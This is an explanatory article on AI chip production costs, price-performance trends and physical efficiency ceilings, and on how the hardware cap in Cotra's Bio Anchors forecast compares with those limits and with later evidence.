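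The seller's margin is currently the largest part of a chip's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip, which implies a margin of about 80%. A Blackwell chip drawing 1,200 watts uses about $5,300 of electricity in five years, nearly as much as it costs to make. If Nvidia sold the chip at production cost instead of $35,000, the combined cost of the chip and its power would fall from about $40,000 to $11,700, a one-time 3.5-fold reduction.

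Competition could shrink the margin over production cost but not remove it, because the margin has to cover research and design. Nvidia's chief executive put spending on its modern chip designs at more than $10 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. That is at least $2,000 per chip if spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI assumes in its cost model.

Memory is the largest production cost, at $2,900 for 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI calculates that its share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Some of this reflects scarcity, since Epoch AI finds that memory and packaging capacity were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. New factories could ease both shortages. Packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, adds $1,100, and packages that fail testing add about another $1,000. Better manufacturing could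 bring the cost of failed packages close to zero.

The processor silicon in a B200 costs only about $900. A 300-millimetre wafer costs about $17,000 and has room for roughly 65 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and a B200 needs two.

That wafer price includes the cost of the factory. A $20 billion factory making 30,000 wafers a month would have to recover about $11,000 per wafer to cover its cost in five years. Leading-edge factories have become more expensive with each generation, a tendency known as Rock's law. The cost of a transistor therefore falls only if the number of transistors per wafer grows faster than the cost of making the wafer. Today this has little effect on buyers. Rasgon estimates that only 2.5 to 3% of a data centre's capital cost goes to the chip factory's owner for making the AI chips.

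It would matter much more near the electricity ceiling. Even without margin, memory or packaging, $900 of silicon is about 100 times the $9 electricity bill. The gate spacing that industry roadmaps forecast for 2037 would fit only about 1.6 times as many transistors on a wafer. The rest of the 100-fold reduction would have to come from cheaper wafers, stacked layers of transistors, designs that do more with each transistor, or chips that last longer. Physics seems to allow much denser chips, but whether anyone will pay for the factories to make them is an economic question. At the 2.5-nanometre width that Ho and colleagues take as the smallest possible, a wafer could hold several hundred times as many transistors.

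Chip lifetime also depends mostly on economics. In Epoch AI's data centre model, the yearly cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Owners now replace chips mainly because better ones appear. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If progress stopped at a physical ceiling, owners would have less reason to replace working chips and would keep them longer, so the hardware cost per operation would keep falling for a while.

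### How fast price-performance is improving

Two current estimates of the growth in performance per dollar differ considerably. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips compares successive generations since the early 2010s and gives a doubling about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. An older Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors found almost the same rate as the overview for 2006 to 2021.

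The 49% figure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it rises when they switch to better chips as well as when better chips appear. It also covers only twelve quarters and one major change of generation. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as most spending moved to Blackwell. The older study shows a similar effect, with price-performance doubling every 2.07 years among processors used in machine learning and every 2.46 years among all processors. Epoch AI thought part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better processors. For a forecast over several decades, the slower rate seems safer.

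Average performance per dollar also depends on which price is used for each chip. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its margin. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise the average without any technical progress.

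The results also depend on numerical precision. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series multiplies speed by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by counting only 32-bit operations, but Nvidia has almost stopped improving those. For each dollar of purchase price, Rubin does 4.8 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations, and about 6% more 32-bit operations. Over the four years between the two chips, these gains averaged 48%, 22% and 1 to 2% a year.

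Rising memory prices have recently offset much of the progress. Rubin does about 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the GB300 it succeeds. But Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack, which costs roughly $4 million, so a buyer would get only about 20% more computation per dollar spent on the rack.

### When the trends would meet the ceiling

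Total price-performance can approach the electricity ceiling but never reach it, because hardware always costs something. A useful marker is the date when the hardware cost per operation falls to what electricity would cost per operation at the ceiling. If energy efficiency had also reached its limit by then, total price-performance would be half the ceiling.

At its purchase price, Rubin delivers 1.0 × 10^20 4-bit operations per dollar over five years. The CMOS ceiling is 1.7 × 10^23, about 1,700 times higher. If operations per dollar grow by 49% a year from the end of 2026, hardware would reach the ceiling in about 19 years, around 2045. At 32% a year, it would take about 27 years, until around 2053. If the true ceiling is five times higher or lower, the first date moves by four years and the second by six.

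Energy efficiency would reach its limit sooner, in about 2044, if it improved by 40% a year from Rubin's fastest setting. Electricity would then make up about a third of the cost of chips and power if hardware price-performance grew at 49% a year, but only 6% if it grew at 32%. In the slower case, the price of hardware would limit how much computation a dollar could buy for at least another decade.

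## Using and judging a cap on hardware progress in AI forecasts

A forecast that extends the price-performance trend to 2100 needs a cap, a level at which the trend stops. The best-known cap is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra assumed that price-performance would not pass 10^24 FLOP per dollar before 2100.

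### What Bio Anchors computes

Cotra's Bio Anchors report estimates the chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by a given year. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the approach treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms, as a probability distribution built from six comparisons with biology. Three forecasts then determine how much of that distribution is affordable each year: how many FLOP a dollar buys, how much the largest spender would pay for one training run, and how fast better algorithms reduce the FLOP required. Cotra's inputs give a 46% chance by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

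Two of the comparisons, or anchors, are the total computation a human brain does while growing up and the total computation animals' nervous systems did over all of evolution. The three neural-network anchors assume a model that takes about as much computation to run as the brain does. They differ in horizon, which is roughly how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has.

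Cotra limited spending on one training run to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. With US GDP at about $21 trillion in 2020, the limit reaches about $2.2 trillion in 2100. The last column of the table shows each anchor's requirement in 2100 divided by that limit.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Median FLOP, 2100 algorithms | FLOP/$ needed in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
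| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^13 |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 10^34 | 4.5 × 10^21 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^36 | 4.5 × 10^23 |

### The hardware inputs

Cotra assumed 4 × 10^17 FLOP/$ in 2025, a price that halves every 2.5 years, and the maximum of 10^24. The time to reach the maximum follows from these:

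1. 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) is a factor of 2.5 million.
2. That takes 21.3 halvings of the price, since 2^21.3 is about 2.5 million.
3. At 2.5 years each, they take 53 years, until 2078.

The model uses a curve that flattens as it nears the maximum, so it would get close somewhat later than this.

*Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) describes the cap as 6 orders of magnitude of progress, half of what the previous 60 years brought. That roughly matches the progress the cap allows from 2025, a factor of 2.5 million, or 6.4 orders of magnitude. Counted from 2020, the cap allows about 7. Cotra's 2020 baseline was an Nvidia V100 chip, rented for about $1 an hour and running at a third of its peak speed of 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, which gives 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/$. Running the 2.5-year trend back from 2025 gives a similar figure, 10^17.

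The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise between two trends. From 2008 to 2018 the price had halved only every three or four years, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. Before the mid-2000s it had halved every one to two years, and that trend had lasted much longer, through more than one change of hardware. Cotra did not want to extrapolate from one slow decade to a period several times as long. A technical adviser also said that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was substantially more powerful than the V100, which suggested a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

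For the first 20 years or so, Cotra could list where the gains might come from:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer chip life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialization and optimization | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

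The factor of 6 is the product of 3 for moving less data and 2 for using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. The separate factor of 3 for transistors may be conservative, because Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an analysis that considers 20 to 100 times today's transistor density achievable, although density is not the same as efficiency. The savings from longer product cycles and chip life depend on progress slowing, so they would come late.

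A 144-fold gain in 20 years means the price of computation halves every 2.8 years, close to the assumed trend. But it covers only 2.2 of the 7 orders of magnitude between 2020 price-performance and the cap. The remaining factor of about 70,000 would have to come from improvements nobody has identified or from new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing. Cotra expected price-performance to pass the cap eventually, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The cap is therefore a guess about how far progress will get by 2100, and Cotra did not derive it from physics.

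Cotra acknowledged that these inputs were weak. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's report as calling the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all its quantitative estimates. Cotra had read none of the chip industry's own forecasts and had interviewed no hardware experts. Cotra thought the price forecast was most plausible up to about 2040. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the report, describes its quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

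### Testing the cap against physics

Even if hardware were free, reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP/$ would require 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/J, since a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules at 10 cents per kWh. The table compares this efficiency with the central CMOS ceilings of Ho and colleagues, and shows how the comparison changes with the prices of power and hardware.

| Assumption | FLOP/J needed | Multiple of the FP4 ceiling | Multiple of the FP16 ceiling |
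|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per kWh, free hardware | 2.8 × 10^16 | 6 | 95 |
| 5 cents per kWh, free hardware | 1.4 × 10^16 | 3 | 47 |
| 1 cent per kWh, free hardware | 2.8 × 10^15 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| 10 cents per kWh, hardware costs as much as power | 5.6 × 10^16 | 12 | 190 |

The 16-bit column matches Cotra's baseline more closely, because that baseline is a 16-bit speed. The 4-bit column is relevant if developers can train transformative models in that format. If the factor-of-five spread in the efficiency ceilings follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true 4-bit ceiling has about a one in seven chance of being high enough for the cap at 10 cents, and the true 16-bit ceiling has about a one in 400 chance.

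The thermodynamic limit is less restrictive, since the required efficiency is about 3 orders of magnitude below Forethought's Landauer-based figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Under the least favourable assumptions considered earlier, however, the limit is only 3 × 10^15 FLOP/J, which would make Cotra's cap about nine times too high for any chip that erases bits.

So a cap of 10^24 is probably too high for ordinary silicon at today's electricity prices. It is easier to defend if the forecaster, like Cotra, expects a new kind of hardware before 2100.

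### How much the cap matters

The cap has little effect on the forecast for 2050. On Cotra's trend, a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP that year, which is 1/25 of even the 16-bit CMOS ceiling of 10^22 FLOP/$. The trend would reach that ceiling in about 2061 and the 4-bit ceiling in about 2072.

The cap matters more for 2100, mainly through the evolution anchor. The long-horizon median requires 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP/$, which either CMOS ceiling would allow. The evolution median requires 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP/$, which is below Cotra's cap but above both CMOS ceilings. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that even with Cotra's cap, the evolution anchor reaches 50% only around 2090 and then stays there, because hardware and algorithms have both hit their assumed limits.

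The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Bio Anchors rests mostly on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but here it refers to cheaper computation in general. With no hardware progress after 2020, the model still gives a 34% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2100. An 864-fold gain raises this to 52%, an 86,400-fold gain to 66%, and Cotra's assumed gain of about 8.6 million-fold to 78%.

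Those figures rise by about 6 percentage points for each OOM of hardware progress, roughly as expected when the training requirement is spread over some 20 OOM. By interpolation, the 4-bit CMOS ceiling would lower the chance by 2100 from 78% to about 74%, and the 16-bit ceiling to about 66%. Nostalgebraist is right that hardware progress accounts for more than half of the 78%, but the result depends much less on which plausible cap one chooses than on whether one assumes any hardware progress at all.

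In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett objected to the speed of hardware progress that Cotra assumed. Barnett expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips neared physical limits, and thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. At 3.5 years per halving, the trend would reach the cap in 2099. Barnett also objected that Cotra had used single numbers for hardware, spending and algorithms, so the final distribution left out the uncertainty in them. A commenter replied that including this uncertainty would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

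Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky had argued that every way of running the model pointed to transformative AI this century. Even a conservative run with a 4-OOM cap on hardware progress gave a 50% chance by 2100. Barnett conceded that this made Karnofsky "technically correct, by the slimmest of margins". A 4-OOM cap alone would give nearly 60% by the interpolation above, so the conservative run presumably assumed slower progress elsewhere too.

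Another commenter on Barnett's post, who works in the chip industry, thought the cost of factories might stop progress before physical limits do. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's entire yearly output by about 2080, just after Cotra's trend reaches its cap. The usual objection is that each factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The commenter responded that this stops helping once the world can't afford even one factory.

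In a 2022 forecasting tournament, about 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted the retail price of computing in 2024 and 2050. Hadshar calculated that their median answers implied an even slower trend, with the price halving every 4.1 years. Putting this and the superforecasters' other forecasts into Cotra's model lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and by 2100 from 78% to about 60%.

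Lower spending forecasts account for most of that drop by 2050. At the superforecasters' prices, a dollar in 2050 buys about one-ninth as much computation as on Cotra's trend. Their spending forecasts imply that the largest training run that year will cost under $300 million, while Cotra's inputs allow about $500 billion. The tournament question also covered widely used processors in general, so forecasters had no reason to count gains specific to AI chips, such as lower precision. One team reported that most of its members had relied on outdated price data.

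### The record so far

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecasts with later developments. It drew on John Crox's review, which used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 to assess Tom Davidson's 2023 update to the model. Cotra and Davidson had been close on the growth of both FLOP per dollar and spending, but they put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI put it at about 200%. Effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

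The good rating for FLOP per dollar applies to its growth rate. A halving of the price per FLOP every 2.5 years matches Epoch AI's long-run figure for successive chips, but part of that improvement comes from using fewer bits per number. At 16 bits, the improvement from the H100 to Rubin is equivalent to a halving every 3.5 years, which is in the middle of Barnett's range.

Cotra's starting level for price-performance was too low. In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 figure from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/$ because the A100 did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Multiplied together, these corrections give roughly the tenfold increase.

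The error in estimating algorithmic progress affected the forecast far more than any plausible error in the hardware cap would. Growth of 200% a year instead of 30% adds 3.6 OOM over ten years, while the hardware cap would not limit progress for decades. Cotra had also capped algorithmic progress, at 2 to 5 OOM depending on the anchor. If algorithms improved threefold every year from 2020, they reached the 2-OOM caps by about 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist was right in spirit because the model did depend heavily on one or two roughly guessed numbers, though the Moore's law estimate was not the one that turned out wrong.

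### Bounds on a single run and on total progress

A ceiling on energy efficiency can also limit the size of a single training run. The world used about 5 × 10^20 joules of primary energy in 2021. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year-long run using that much energy at the 16-bit efficiency ceiling could do about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, roughly 10 billion times as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. At 10 cents per kWh, that much electricity would cost about $14 trillion, six times the Bio Anchors spending limit for a run in 2100, so spending would be the tighter limit.

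At the 16-bit ceiling, the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP would take about 700,000 years. If algorithms improved as much as Cotra allowed, the requirement would fall to 10^36 FLOP, which would take seven years, or five months at the 4-bit ceiling. This bound is better evidence against training by brute-force evolution with 2020 algorithms than against transformative AI in general, because four of the six anchors have medians below 10^35 FLOP even without better algorithms. Ho and colleagues think longer runs would probably need a radical change, such as adiabatic computing.

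Forethought's estimate of how far AI could progress in total also allows for growth in the world's energy supply. It estimates that chip technology could improve by 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) within ordinary silicon, a figure taken from Ho and colleagues, and by about 6 OOM if chips approach Landauer's limit. Chip production could grow by about 5 OOM, because AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add another 9 OOM, bringing the potential growth in chip production to 14 OOM.

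Forethought estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOM). It assumes that a future model, GPT-6, will take 10^29 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would gain 5 OOM. It then adds 4 to 10 OOM for better data and algorithms than the brain's, which gives a range of 9 to 15 OOM with a midpoint of 12.

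Software alone contributes 12 OOM. Adding chip technology brings the total to 18, and adding chip production brings it to 23 if production is limited to Earth, or 32 if it uses all of the Sun's energy. Restricting chips to ordinary silicon would lower the last three totals by 4 OOM. The software estimate ranges from 9 to 15 OOM and assumes that a FLOP in a model is about as useful as one in a brain, so better knowledge of the chip ceiling would not make the totals much more certain.

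### Checks to make on any cap

Five checks catch most of the problems with a cap on hardware progress:

1. The cap and the baseline should use the same precision. A 4-bit cap over a 16-bit baseline can add 1.2 OOM of apparent headroom.
2. Headroom in OOM needs a baseline year and value. Cotra's 2022 revision of the 2025 figure reduces the distance to the same cap from 6.4 to 5.4 OOM.
3. A cap in FLOP/$ implies an electricity price. The central 4-bit CMOS ceiling would allow 10^24 FLOP/$ only if power cost less than about 1.7 cents per kWh and hardware were free.
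4. The cap should match the technology the forecast assumes. A limit for ordinary silicon is too low for a forecast that expects reversible or optical chips, and a Landauer-based limit is too high for one that does not.
5. The forecast may never reach the cap. At the superforecasters' rate, price-performance would get to 10^24 FLOP/$ only in about 2109, so raising the cap would make almost no difference to a forecast that ends in 2100.
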